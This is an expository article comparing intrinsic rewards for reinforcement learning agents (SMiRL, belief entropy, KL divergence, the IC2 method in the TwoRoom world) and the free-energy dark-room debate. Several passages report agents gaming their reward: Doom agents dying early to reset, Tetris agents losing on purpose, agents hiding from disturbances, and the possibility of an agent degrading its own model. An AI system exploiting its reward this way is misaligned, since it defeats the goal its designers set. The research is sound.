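# Intrinsic rewards for predictable or controllable latent states: belief entropy, KL divergence and niche creation compared

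## Agents that act on beliefs without a task reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a neural network, by trial and error. At each time step the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight. In most applications a person writes the reward for one task, such as the score in a video game. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023) call this an extrinsic reward in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* and describe where it fails. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* the agent scores only when it finds an object or reaches the exit of a room. Both take many correct moves, so an agent that tries actions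 at random almost never gets a reward to learn from.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines an intrinsic reward as one that depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime. A designer can add this reward to a task score, with a weight on each, or use it alone. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses intrinsic rewards alone. Its agents receive camera images but no score, and they earn reward according to what they have inferred about parts of the world they may not currently see. The paper compares several such rewards using the same learned model, which makes it useful for seeing how similar-looking formulas lead to different behaviour.

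### Seeking novelty and avoiding surprise

Most work on intrinsic reward encourages agents to seek unfamiliar states. A simple version bases the reward on visit counts. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), the novelty reward for a state is the negative logarithm of its share of all visits so far, so a state with 1 percent of the visits gives more than six times the reward of a state with half of them.

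The opposite tradition comes from theoretical neuroscience. According to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things persist by keeping their surprise low. As Lundh (2026) notes in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, "surprise" is a technical term for how improbable an outcome is under a model and has little to do with the everyday feeling. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built a training method on this idea in *SMIRL*. Their method, surprise minimizing reinforcement learning (SMiRL), rewards states that are likely given the states seen so far in the episode, which is roughly the count-based novelty reward with its sign flipped.

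Berseth and colleagues argue that a reward and its negative can both be sensible, depending on the environment. In what they call a stable environment, little happens until the agent does something purposeful, so it needs skill to find novelty but can avoid surprise by sitting still. In an unstable environment, disruptive events happen whatever the agent does. One of their examples is Tetris, where the pieces keep falling, so the player encounters novelty without trying but needs skill to keep the board orderly.

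An agent rewarded for unpredictability can get stuck in front of a source of endless randomness, a failure researchers call the noisy-TV problem. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) explains it with a television that shows white noise. Each frame is improbable and so scores high on surprise, but after a while a viewer has nothing left to learn from watching.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, proved that maximizing surprise reward can require an agent to choose known randomness over learning about its environment. Their hypothetical machine has an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent chooses between an inspection mode, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display blank, and a play mode, which keeps the display producing random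 digits and colours with known probabilities. For every discount factor between zero and one, a policy maximizes surprise reward if and only if it skips the inspection. Because the machine was constructed for the proof, the result doesn't establish how often trained agents develop this preference.

An agent that minimizes surprise can succeed by staying where nothing happens, which is known as the dark room problem. Defenders of the free-energy principle reply that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* points to prior beliefs that natural selection has built into organisms, such as an aversion to dehydration, and argues that most agents would find confinement in a dark room highly surprising. Lundh accepts this reply, and it seems fair for animals. It helps much less for a SMiRL agent, which fits its model of familiar states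 to the current episode and so comes to predict darkness after enough time in the dark.

### Hidden states, beliefs and visitation

An agent can use a dark room as a refuge only because it can't see out. The standard framework for agents with a limited view is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate it with a robot in an office building whose corridors look alike. The agent never sees the environment's true state directly. Each action changes the state probabilistically, and the resulting state produces an observation, also probabilistically. Since one observation can fit many states, the agent has to keep track of its history. It can summarize this history without loss in a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states given all observations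 and actions so far.

Their smallest example shows how a belief changes. Four squares lie in a row, and the third is a goal that looks different from the other three, which all look the same. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. At first the belief puts one third on each ordinary square. The agent moves east and does not see the goal. The update has two steps:

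- Predict. The move alone gives probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30 for the four squares.
- Correct. Not seeing the goal rules out the third square. The other three probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

After another move east, still with no goal in sight, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent has become fairly sure that it stands at the far right, though it has seen nothing but identical squares. In symbols, the new belief in a state s′ after action a and observation o is proportional to

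P(o | s′, a) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where b is the old belief. The sum is the prediction and the factor in front is the correction.

Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that the framework does not distinguish actions that gather information from actions that change the world, because in general every action does both. This matters for every reward discussed below, since an agent can become more certain of where something is either by looking at it or by pinning it down.

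Rhinehart and colleagues keep this framework but remove the task reward, leaving a set of hidden states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and the probabilities of each observation. Unlike the corridor robot, their agent has no list of the possible states. It receives only images, so it has to learn its own variable z, the latent state, to represent the hidden state of the environment. Its belief at time t, written q_t, is a distribution over z. In a cartoon from the paper, an agent chops down a tree while a goat wanders out of view, and the agent becomes less certain where the goat is. It can reduce this uncertainty by going to look for the goat, and can keep it low by building a fence around the animal.

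One more distribution separates looking from fencing. The visitation distribution of a policy gives the share of time that the environment spends in each state:

d(s) = (1/T) Σ_t Pr(s_t = s),

where T is the number of time steps in the episode. Its counterpart for an agent that holds only beliefs is the latent visitation q̄, the average of the beliefs held so far in the episode. A goat that roams in full view leaves each belief sharp but spreads the average over the whole meadow. A fenced goat keeps both narrow.

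### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Researchers use a few quantities from information theory to turn "sharp", "spread" and "familiar" into rewards. Suppose a particle is in one of four cells, A, B, C and D, and a belief p gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

The surprise of an outcome x is −log₂ p(x). Finding the particle in A carries 1 bit of surprise, B carries 2 bits, and C or D carries 3. An outcome with probability one carries none. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.)

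Entropy is the expected surprise when outcomes really do follow p:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits.

Entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes, when four cells are equally likely, and 0 when the belief puts all its probability on one cell. The entropy of the corridor robot's belief starts at about 1.58 bits, then falls to 1.37 after its first move and 1.08 after its second.

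The latent visitation needs separate treatment because an agent can be certain of the particle's position at every step while the particle keeps moving. Suppose the belief places the particle in A with certainty at one step and in B with certainty at the next. Each belief has zero entropy, but their average, half A and half B, has an entropy of 1 bit.

Cross-entropy is the expected surprise when outcomes follow p but the surprise comes from another distribution m:

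H(p, m) = −Σ p(x) log₂ m(x).

If m treats all four cells as equally likely, every outcome carries 2 bits, so the cross-entropy is 2 bits. The excess over the entropy is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p || m) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / m(x)] = H(p, m) − H(p) = 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 bits.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so cross-entropy can never fall below entropy. SMiRL uses this inequality. Berseth and colleagues want the distribution of states the agent visits to have low entropy, but the agent has only an estimate of that distribution. The expected surprise under this estimate is an upper bound on the entropy, and the agent learns to lower this bound.

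A reward built on a KL divergence has to specify which belief comes first, because swapping the two can change the value. Let c be a belief that puts all its probability on A. Then KL(c || p) is 1 bit, because A has probability one half under p. KL(p || c) is infinite, because three cells have nonzero probability under p and zero probability under c.

Mutual information measures how much an observation O is expected to reduce uncertainty about a hidden variable Z:

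I(Z; O) = H(Z) − H(Z | O),

where H(Z | O) is the entropy that remains, averaged over the possible observations. Let the agent look into cell A and nowhere else. Half the time it finds the particle there and no entropy remains. Half the time it finds the cell empty, and the belief becomes 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 over the other three cells, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The average remainder is 0.75 bits, so the look is worth 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit.

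The KL divergence from the belief before the look to the belief after it also averages 1 bit, since it is 1 bit whether or not the particle is there. Entropy, however, drops by 1.75 bits after a hit and by only 0.25 bits after a miss. A reward for the drop in entropy and a reward for the change in belief are therefore equal on average here, but they differ for each individual look.

Barto and colleagues use the name Bayesian surprise for the KL divergence between an agent's beliefs before and after an observation, where the beliefs are about how the world works. This divergence shrinks as the agent watches the noisy television, because its beliefs adjust to the randomness. Beliefs about the current state of the world can keep changing even after the agent has learned the world's rules. For example, an agent can know exactly how particles move at random and still gain information each time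 it checks where one has gone.

### TwoRoom

Rhinehart and colleagues built a small grid world, TwoRoom, in which these quantities diverge. A wall separates an empty "dark room" on the left from a busy room on the right, where particles move and bounce off the walls. The agent sees only a small area around itself. It can move in four directions, do nothing, or "tag" a particle within view, which stops that particle permanently. None of the intrinsic rewards refers to particles or tagging.

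The agent tags particles mainly because its field of view is small. It has difficulty keeping several moving particles in sight at once, and it becomes less certain about a particle that leaves the view. A tagged particle stays put, so the agent's belief about its position remains accurate when the agent looks away. The authors liken this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that uses information about gas molecules to sort them into one side of a container. They say they treat the connection to thermodynamics informally, and the comparison of rewards does not depend on it.

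An agent in this world can hide in the empty room, where its observations hardly change. It can also watch the particles, finding and following them without interfering, or it can stop them. In the paper's illustration, an agent that minimizes the surprise of its observations often hides, an agent rewarded for information about the latent state watches, and an agent trained with the paper's method, Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2), seeks out the particles and stops them.

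Five rewards enter the comparison. At any given step in TwoRoom, they correspond to these questions:

- SMiRL reward: how likely is the current view, given the views so far in this episode?
- Certainty reward: how concentrated is the current belief about where everything is?
- State information gain reward: how far did the newest observation move the belief from the model's prediction?
- Niche creation reward: how likely are the states in the current belief, on average, under the latent visitation?
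- Visitation-KL reward, the main reward of IC2: how closely does the current belief, including its spread, match the latent visitation?

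## Rewarding familiar states, and why the agent may hide

Of the five rewards, only SMiRL's needs no belief about hidden states. Berseth and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state at every step, so surprise depends only on which states it has visited and how often. The idea of minimizing surprise comes from the free-energy principle, whose advocates had tried it on a standard control problem before SMiRL.

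Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, solved the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Their agent received no reward. It adjusted its internal states and its actions to minimize free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than surprise. Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, explained why the agent minimizes free energy instead of surprise itself. An agent cannot compute its surprise, but it can compute free energy, and reducing free energy lowers the upper bound on surprise.

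Because a SMiRL agent sees the state, it can fit a simple probability density to the states of the episode and compute surprise from that density. Related methods from the free-energy tradition encode the task in a fixed distribution over the states the agent ought to reach. Berseth and colleagues dropped this distribution, so a SMiRL agent normally relies only on its own recent history.

### One step of SMiRL

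At the start of an episode the record of visited states contains only the first state. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The policy receives the current state, the parameters θ of the density fitted so far, and the number of states in the record. It picks an action.
2. The environment moves to a new state, s_t.
3. The agent receives the reward r_t = log p_t(s_t), where p_t is the density it had fitted before the move.
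4. The agent adds s_t to the record and refits the density by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded states most probable.

After a batch of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.

The densities can be very crude. For Tetris, Berseth and colleagues store one number per board cell, θ_i, the share of boards so far in which that cell held a block. With s_i equal to 1 for a filled cell and 0 for an empty one, the reward is

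r = Σ_i [s_i log θ_i + (1 − s_i) log(1 − θ_i)].

Take a cell that held a block in one board out of ten. If it is empty on the next board it costs the agent 0.15 bits, and if it is filled it costs 3.3 bits. For robots and for Doom, where the measurements are continuous, the density is a separate normal distribution for each measurement, with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i. Leaving out a constant, the reward becomes

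r = −Σ_i [log σ_i + (s_i − μ_i)² / (2σ_i²)].

The second term penalizes any departure from the episode's average. The first term is larger when the measurement has varied little so far. An agent can therefore get more reward now by returning to its usual state, and more later by narrowing its usual range.

The policy needs the density's parameters, θ, because the same state can earn different rewards. A nearly empty Tetris board scores well if most boards in the episode were nearly empty and badly if most were half full. Standard algorithms assume the Markov property, meaning that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Berseth and colleagues restore this property by combining the game state, θ and the step count into one augmented state. The step count determines how far a new state moves the mean. The tenth state moves it a tenth of the way towards itself,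 while the thousandth moves it only a thousandth of the way. Given all three, the update of θ is deterministic and the rule for the reward never changes.

One variant, used for complicated states, gives up this guarantee. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a short code from which it can reconstruct the original. The density is fitted to the current episode's codes, but the network is trained across episodes because a single episode holds too little data. The same state can therefore earn different rewards early and late in training. This did no visible harm, and the agents learned faster on one of the Doom tasks and two of the robot tasks.

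### What the reward bounds

Let d_t be the distribution of the state at step t over many episodes with the same policy. The identity from the previous section, cross-entropy equals entropy plus KL divergence, gives for each step

−E[log p_t(s_t)] = H(d_t) + KL(d_t || p_t) ≥ H(d_t).

Summing over the episode gives

Σ_t H(d_t) ≤ −Σ_t E[log p_t(s_t)].

The right-hand side is the expected sum of rewards with its sign reversed, so increasing that sum lowers an upper bound on the summed state entropy. The gap between the two sides is the summed KL divergence, so they are equal exactly when the fitted density matches the true distribution at every step.

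The average surprise under a density that treats board cells as independent usually won't match the cells' joint entropy. For example, if two cells are always both filled or both empty, with equal probability, their joint entropy is 1 bit, but this density gives 2 bits of surprise.

Pooling over time also loosens the bound, and this affects behaviour more. If the earlier particle keeps alternating, certainly in A at one step and certainly in B at the next, each H(d_t) is zero. But the episode's density puts half its probability on each cell, so the penalty is 1 bit per step. SMiRL thus penalizes even perfectly predictable movement.

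The derivation also treats p_t as fixed in advance, but in practice the agent fits p_t to the same episode whose next state it scores. Suppose each episode places an agent in one of four rooms at random, and the agent stays there. The state has 2 bits of entropy across episodes, yet within any one episode the surprise soon falls close to zero, well below the supposed lower bound. Surprise under an episode's own density instead bounds the entropy that remains once the episode's history is known. An agent can therefore score well by settling quickly in any of the four rooms.

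### Tetris, Doom and falling robots

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with an "oracle" trained on the task's own score and with two novelty-seeking methods. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards the agent when it poorly predicts the effects of its actions. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and rewards the agent for states where the copy is inaccurate, which tend to be unfamiliar.

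Their Tetris board was four cells wide and ten high, with pieces made of three squares. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing, doing about as well as an oracle trained to avoid losing. Clearing rows keeps the board close to its usual, mostly empty state. The novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse during training. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) repeated the Tetris test in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* and found that agents learned better from a surprise-based reward than from the game's own reward. This is probably because the game's reward arrives only when the player loses, while the surprise-based reward arrives at every step.

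In the two Doom tasks, *TakeCover* and *DefendTheLine*, enemies throw fireballs at the player. The SMiRL agent received no explicit penalty for being hit, but explosions fill the screen with unusual pixels, and the agent learned to dodge the fireballs. It took less damage than the novelty-seeking agents, whose performance again declined with training.

The robot tasks used a simulated humanoid that moves in a plane, and the authors counted the share of episodes in which it fell:

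- On *Cliff*, the robot starts out sliding towards an edge at one metre per second. It learned to brace itself against the ground.
- On *Pedestal*, random forces push the robot while boxes fly at it. It learned to stay on top.
- On *Treadmill*, the platform carries the robot backwards. It learned to jump forward, which kept it on for longer, but SMiRL alone did not produce a good walking gait.

Over 12 training runs per method, SMiRL reduced falls in the cliff, pedestal and treadmill tasks. The novelty-seeking robots jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill, because there are many more ways to fall than to stand.

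Adding a novelty reward to SMiRL improved the treadmill gait. An agent can be rewarded for both familiarity and novelty because SMiRL compares a state with the current episode, while the novelty methods compare it with everything seen in training. The agent can try new behavior to find a calmer way of spending each episode.

*HauntedHouse* shows this most clearly. Enemies chase the agent through a small grid world, but they can't enter a room on the far side. The doors on the way to it change position in every episode, so the agent must pass through unfamiliar views to reach it. The trained agent searched for the doors, and its surprise was higher early in the episode and much lower afterwards. But it learned this only with a bonus for going to rarely visited locations. With the SMiRL reward alone, it didn't explore enough to reach the safe room. The detour increases the total reward over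 a whole episode, but an agent that has never seen the safe room has no reason to look for it.

SMiRL can also supplement a task score, as r_task + α·r_SMiRL, where α sets the weight of surprise. In *DefendTheLine* and a walking task, the combined reward sped up learning and reduced deaths and falls. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) found that the benefit depends on α, using a simulated controller that sets hourly electricity prices for office workers. With α at 0.12, the controller reached its best result after about 50,000 steps instead of 110,000. At 0.01 the extra reward made no real difference, and at 0.25 and above the controller settled on worse prices than it found without SMiRL, perhaps because it stopped exploring too early.

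### Ending the episode early

An appendix to the SMiRL paper reports that agents in Doom learned to die as soon as possible, because a new game puts the player back near the familiar starting position. Berseth and colleagues had to switch on "god mode", a setting in which the player cannot die. In Tetris, agents piled the pieces into a single tower and lost quickly, so the researchers introduced "soft resets", in which the board clears after a loss but the episode and its record continue.

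The Tetris reward also gives the agent a reason to end the game early. It is a sum of log-probabilities, so it can never rise above zero, and each additional step can only lower the total.

The results still hold despite these fixes. Without any further reward for survival, agents in fixed-length episodes learned to dodge and to clear rows, and robots on *Cliff* and *Pedestal* still fell less often when a fall no longer ended the episode, though training under this condition went poorly on *Treadmill*. But the designers had removed an easier way to avoid surprise before the useful behaviour appeared.

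### Where surprise minimization should work

Berseth and colleagues measure how unstable an environment is by training one agent to minimize surprise (SMiRL) and another to seek novelty (RND). They subtract the entropy of the states a random policy visits from the entropy of the states each agent visits, then add the two differences to get the relative entropy gap. A negative gap indicates an unstable environment, where a random policy already meets plenty of variety, so seeking novelty adds little entropy and SMiRL can remove a lot. In a stable environment, a random policy stays within a narrow range of states, which leaves much more room to raise entropy than to lower it.

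| Environment | Novelty seeking minus random | SMiRL minus random | Relative entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover (Doom) | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault (Atari) | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders (Atari) | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival (Atari) | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid (Atari) | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
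| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The sign of the gap is more informative than its size. The environments use different kinds of density over different numbers of measurements, so −43 in Doom and −10 in Tetris can't be compared directly. Large changes can also nearly cancel in the sum. In Gravitar, SMiRL lowered the entropy considerably and novelty seeking raised it by slightly more, so the sum doesn't show how far entropy could move in each direction. In River Raid, the SMiRL agent ended up with higher entropy than a random one, which suggests that training failed. The gap therefore depends on how well the two agents learned as well as on the environment.

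Berseth and colleagues expected from these numbers that SMiRL would do well on their own tasks and poorly on most Atari games, which lack a clear negative gap. In Assault, which was an exception, the agent hid on the left of the screen but also became good at shooting ships.

Later results fit the general prediction but complicate the measure. Hugessen and colleagues trained a surprise-minimizing agent on the Atari game Freeway, where the player crosses a road full of traffic. It scored zero, while an agent rewarded for maximizing surprise made good progress. Freeway has plenty of movement, but the player can't stop the cars, and an environment's disorder helps a surprise-minimizing agent only if the agent's actions can reduce it.

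Even then, success doesn't always bring more order. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, Hugessen and colleagues found that an agent trained on the score visited states with about the same entropy as a random agent did. SMiRL's best results come from games where losing looks disordered, and the SMiRL paper says the reward should help when a task involves avoiding unpredictable situations such as falling or dying.

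### The dark room

People have objected since the idea was first proposed that an agent that minimizes surprise should simply hide. *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Friston's 2009 paper on the usual first reaction of friends and colleagues: in that case I should "close my eyes or head for a dark room".

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents its authors' disagreement as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, asks where the probabilities that define surprise come from. If an agent may interpret its sensations in any way, then some interpretation makes any behaviour unsurprising, and the free-energy principle becomes true by definition. If the probabilities are the frequencies of the raw sensory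 data, the agent's best strategy is to block out its senses, or to find the least stimulating place and stay there.

Thornton illustrates the first problem with robot cameras at a football stadium, one of which picks up a pink blob. A camera whose model treats images made of blobs as normal minimizes surprise by doing nothing, while one with human-like knowledge of football recognizes an elephant on the pitch and minimizes surprise by fleeing.

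As described earlier, Friston replies that surprise is relative to a model. He distinguishes the variability of sensations, H(s), from average surprise given a model m, H(s | m). In a dark room, H(s) is low, but H(s | m) can still be high for a creature whose model, shaped by evolution and development, predicts a rich, changing environment, so it will leave. Some animals do live in caves, and Friston takes them as support for this account, since their models fit that environment.

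In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) argue against three explanations of why an agent that only minimizes prediction error would leave a dark room. The first is hunger, but hunger in a dark room is highly predictable, since it gets worse until the agent dies. The second is curiosity, which might improve later predictions, but people also dance and ride rollercoasters, with no obvious gain in predictive skill. The third is that we predict we won't stay in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone think this is either false, since people may hold no such prediction, or trivial, since the same reasoning could explain any behaviour, such as giving to charity because we predict that we will.

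The defenders answered in two ways. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that organisms have "optimistic" predictions, for instance of adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and act to make them true. They consider the theory testable because specifying an organism and its niche fixes its initial expectations, and everything else has to follow from those. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, point to expected free energy, which covers future observations and actions and includes a term for information gain. An agent that minimizes it over a long period will therefore leave the dark room to learn about the world, even though this increases its prediction error in the short run.

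In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room. Every bodily prediction now comes true, but people would still want to leave. If the optimistic predictions are expanded to include hikes and friends, they amount to a list of desires, which the theory was supposed to do without. Sun and Firestone also ask how long the "long run" is, since Seth and colleagues give no figure.

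This dispute is about whether the theory explains human motivation, and on that point Sun and Firestone seem to have the stronger argument. But both sides accept that strong enough built-in expectations would make an agent leave the dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same dependence explicit. An agent with preferences minimizes free energy through different behaviour than an agent without them, and the preferences rule out the dark room.

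### An agent with no preferences to fall back on

A SMiRL agent is in the position that Thornton describes, because its probabilities are frequencies from the current episode. Darkness can quickly become familiar to it. Suppose an agent has spent 12 steps in a busy place that shows four different views at random, and has seen each three times. A fifth view, darkness, is available next door. To avoid zero probabilities, the agent's model adds one to the count of each of the five views. Another busy view then brings about 2.1 bits of surprise, while the first dark view brings 4.1 bits. By the sixth dark step, the surprise has fallen to 1.9 bits. After the twelfth, the agent has accumulated less surprise than if it had stayed in the busy place, and each further dark step adds less than the one before.

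The agent in *HauntedHouse* makes the same trade, accepting more surprise now for less later. The safe room is effectively a dark room that the designers wanted the agent to find. Planning further ahead makes such a refuge more attractive, because the agent goes through the extra surprise of getting there only once. Seth and colleagues' answer doesn't apply to SMiRL, because SMiRL's reward has no term for information gain.

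A designer can supply expectations by filling the agent's record with chosen states before the episode begins, as Berseth and colleagues did. Given a picture of a box or a checkerboard, the agent arranged Tetris pieces to resemble it. Given eight recorded walks of 256 steps each, the robot learned to walk sooner and fell less. An agent given scenes of a busy room would at first find a dark one surprising.

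This remedy has two limits. First, the influence of the seeded states fades as the record grows. After 2,048 steps of standing in the dark, darkness would make up half of a record that began with those eight walks. An animal's aversion to dehydration doesn't fade this way. Second, a person who chooses the initial states has specified a goal, which is what an intrinsic reward was meant to avoid.

### When looking away counts as control

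So far the agent has seen the full state. Moving to a quiet corner of a busy world then doesn't help much, because everything that moves elsewhere is still part of the state and adds to the surprise. To reduce its surprise, the agent has to stop the disturbance or end the episode. A fully visible world is a dark room only if nothing in it moves by itself, as in the static maze where Hugessen and colleagues' surprise minimizer stood still.

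An agent with a limited view can also hide in a busy world. Rhinehart and colleagues note two ways to extend SMiRL to this case. The more direct one treats each observation as if it were the state, so the reward becomes log p(o), where o is what the agent currently sees, and has no term for anything out of sight. An agent facing a blank wall gets the same reward whether the particles behind it are still or moving. The agent hides in TwoRoom because turning away from the particles is rewarded as much as stopping them and usually takes less skill.

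This also weakens the theoretical argument for minimizing the surprise of observations. Friston had argued that the entropy of sensory observations limits the entropy of the hidden states behind them, so an agent with predictable observations must be in a predictable environment. As Rhinehart and colleagues point out, the proof assumes a smooth, reversible mapping between states and observations, so that each observation identifies a single state. This assumption fails when a closed door blocks the agent's view. If a particle is equally likely to be in any of four cells behind the door, the agent's view has an entropy of zero, while the particle's position has an entropy of 2 bits.

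The other extension, which Rhinehart and colleagues use for one of their own rewards, computes surprise on the agent's beliefs about the latent state. If the agent's model keeps track of a moving particle while it is out of view, turning away no longer removes the particle from the calculation.

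## Learning the beliefs and the record of past beliefs

The corridor robot could make exact belief updates because it knew how its moves worked and what each square looked like. An agent that starts with only camera images has to learn both. Rhinehart and colleagues train one latent state-space model for this and compute all the belief-based rewards from its output, so any error in the model carries over into the rewards.

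### One step through the model

At each time step the model does three things:

1. Predict. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, takes the previous latent state and the agent's action and outputs probabilities for the next latent state. It does this without the new image.
2. Correct. A second network takes the new image and outputs an adjustment to each predicted probability. The corrected probabilities form the belief q_t.
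3. Decode. A third network takes a latent state drawn from the belief and tries to reproduce the image.

The correction adds the adjustments to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities and then rescales, which multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on the image. The corridor robot's update had the same form, but its factor was the known probability of the observation in each state. This model has to learn the factor from data and may learn it badly.

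The latent state consists of 16 variables, each with 16 possible values. That makes about 18 billion billion possible states, but if the variables are independent, 256 numbers are enough to describe a distribution over these states. The distribution's entropy lies between 0 and 64 bits. Nobody assigns meanings to the variables, so training determines whether any of them tracks a goat or a particle.

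Assuming that the variables are independent is a strong restriction, as it was for SMiRL's Tetris density. If a box is either on the left moving left or on the right moving right, a belief that treats position and direction as independent also gives probability to a box on the left moving right, which overstates the entropy.

To loosen the restriction, the model keeps five "latent particles" (unrelated to the moving particles in TwoRoom), which are sampled guesses at the latent state. The model predicts and corrects from each guess separately, and the belief is a weighted average of the five results. A guess gets more weight if it explains the image well and was likely under the prediction. Two guesses are enough for the box above, but four such boxes would have 16 combinations, more than five guesses can cover.

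### The training objective

Ideally, training would maximize the probability that the model gives to the recorded images. Computing this probability means summing over every possible latent history, which is infeasible, so Rhinehart and colleagues maximize a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm, the evidence lower bound:

Σ_t { E[log p(o_t | z_t)] − E[KL(q_t(z_t) || p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}))] }.

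The first term measures how well the model reconstructs the image. The decoder treats each pixel as normally distributed with a fixed spread, so apart from a constant this term is minus half the squared error of the reconstruction. It trains the model to store whatever it needs to reproduce the image.

The second term penalizes the gap between the prediction and the corrected belief. Training can shrink this gap by improving the predictions, or by leaving unpredictable details out of the belief. (The state information gain reward is the same divergence, so the model learns to reduce what an agent with that reward tries to increase.)

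Without the reconstruction term, the model could encode every image as the same latent state. Its predictions would then be perfect and its beliefs completely certain, so the certainty reward would reach its maximum whatever the agent did.

An agent might also learn to degrade its own model to earn more reward. IC2 prevents it from doing this directly, since the policies' training signals never update the model. Rhinehart and colleagues made this choice to keep the implementation simple. The agent can still affect the model indirectly, because its behaviour determines part of the training data.

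### The record of past beliefs

SMiRL summarizes an episode with a simple fitted density. IC2 stores every belief and averages them:

q̄_t(z) = (1/t) Σ_{k≤t} q_k(z).

This average of the beliefs can have several peaks. If a box spends half its time at the left wall and half at the right, the average has a peak at each wall, while a normal distribution fitted to the box's position peaks in the middle of the room, where the box has never been.

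The sum also includes the current belief, which limits how surprising a new state can be. At step 100, the current belief makes up a hundredth of the record, so its KL divergence from the record can't exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Without the current belief, the record could give a new state zero probability, which would make the divergence infinite.

Like SMiRL, IC2 starts a new record in each episode, so the agent may settle into a different niche each time. TwoRoom places its moving particles at random, and the agent can tag each one wherever it finds it. If the record covered many episodes, this behaviour would spread the record over the whole room, and the agent would do better to wait until each particle reached its usual cell before tagging it. According to the IC2 paper, the method could use a longer record, but this would take more computation.

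IC2's policy receives only the 256 probabilities that describe the current belief. Unlike SMiRL's policy, it doesn't receive the record or the step count. It therefore can't distinguish two moments with the same belief but different histories, even though their rewards can differ. The model's memory may retain some of the history, but training encourages this only where it helps to predict or reconstruct images.

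### Two policies and one training loop

The model can learn only about what appears in its data. If the agent never meets a moving object, it has no uncertainty about one and can earn a high reward by staying where it is. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore train a second policy to explore. It earns a reward when an ensemble of seven dynamics models, each of which predicts the next latent state, disagrees about what happened:

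r_e = Var_i [log p_i(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})], with z_t drawn from the belief.

If a particle moves left or right with equal probability, seven well-trained models will all assign one half to each outcome. The variance across their predictions is then zero, so the exploration policy earns no intrinsic reward for observing the particle. The predictions are more likely to differ where data are scarce, which makes their variance an easily computed proxy for information gain about the model's parameters.

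The seven models come from different points in training, which takes less computation than training seven networks from scratch. But they may have more errors in common than separately trained networks would.

One round of the algorithm runs as follows:

1. The exploration policy and the control policy each play 20 episodes.
2. All 40 episodes go into a growing dataset.
3. The latent state-space model trains on enough batches to cover about a twentieth of that dataset.
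4. The exploration policy trains on its own 20 episodes, with the disagreement reward.
5. The control policy trains on its own 20 episodes, with whichever intrinsic reward the experiment is testing.

Both policies are trained with proximal policy optimization, a standard method that limits how far each update can change a policy. A TwoRoom episode lasts 100 steps, so a round of 40 episodes takes 4,000 steps, and the full ten million steps allow 2,500 rounds.

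Episodes from the exploration policy train only the model. The model can learn from them that particles exist and that tagged ones stop, but the control policy still has to discover through its own trial and error that tagging increases its reward. The control policy receives no exploration bonus like the one SMiRL needed in *HauntedHouse*.

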